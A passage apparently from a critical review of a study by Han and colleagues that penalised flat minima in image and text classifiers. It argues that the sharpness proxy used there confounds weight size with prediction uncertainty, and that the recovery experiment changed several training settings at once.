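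| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 78% | 60% |
| 100 classes of ImageNet | Small vision transformer | 42% | 38% |
| SST-5, sentiment of sentences | TinyBERT | 44% | 38% |
| SST-5, sentiment of sentences | DistilGPT2 | 45% | 37% |

When they removed the reward partway through training, accuracy rose to about the level that ordinary training reaches. They compare this delayed improvement to grokking. They also rewarded the network for spreading out the features of each class, which normally gather around a single point late in training (neural collapse). This changed neither accuracy nor relative flatness, so a reward that distorts the last layer does not always hurt accuracy.

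However, the reward changed more than flatness. Han and colleagues compute it with the proxy that Opazo criticised,

‖W‖² · ‖φ‖² · (1 − ‖p‖²)

where W holds the classifier's weights, φ the features of an example and p the predicted probabilities. It grows with the size of the weights and with the network's uncertainty, so the reward encourages large weights and unsure predictions. To keep training stable, they capped ‖W‖ at 50 on CIFAR-10 and fixed ‖φ‖ at 1.

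With ten classes, 1 − ‖p‖² is at most 0.9, so the measure could not exceed 50² × 0.9 = 2,250. Just before the reward was removed, it was 2,210. The probabilities in the formula must therefore have been almost equal across the ten classes, although the network still gave the right class the highest score on nearly every training picture. In the ImageNet test, the maximum was 22,275 and the measured value was 22,213. Because the sharp networks also had very low confidence in their predictions, the experiment can't show which of the two properties hurt validation accuracy.

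The recovery has a similar problem. When Han and colleagues removed the reward on CIFAR-10, they also raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, lowered it gradually afterwards, added weight decay and stopped fixing the size of the features. Higher learning rates and weight decay often improve accuracy by themselves. A run that removed only the reward would show how much of the recovery came from that change.

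One of their additional runs counts against the claim that flatness is necessary for good generalisation. With a reward a tenth as strong, the CIFAR-10 network stayed sharp by their measure and fitted almost all the training data, yet its validation accuracy was only slightly below the 78% reached with ordinary training.
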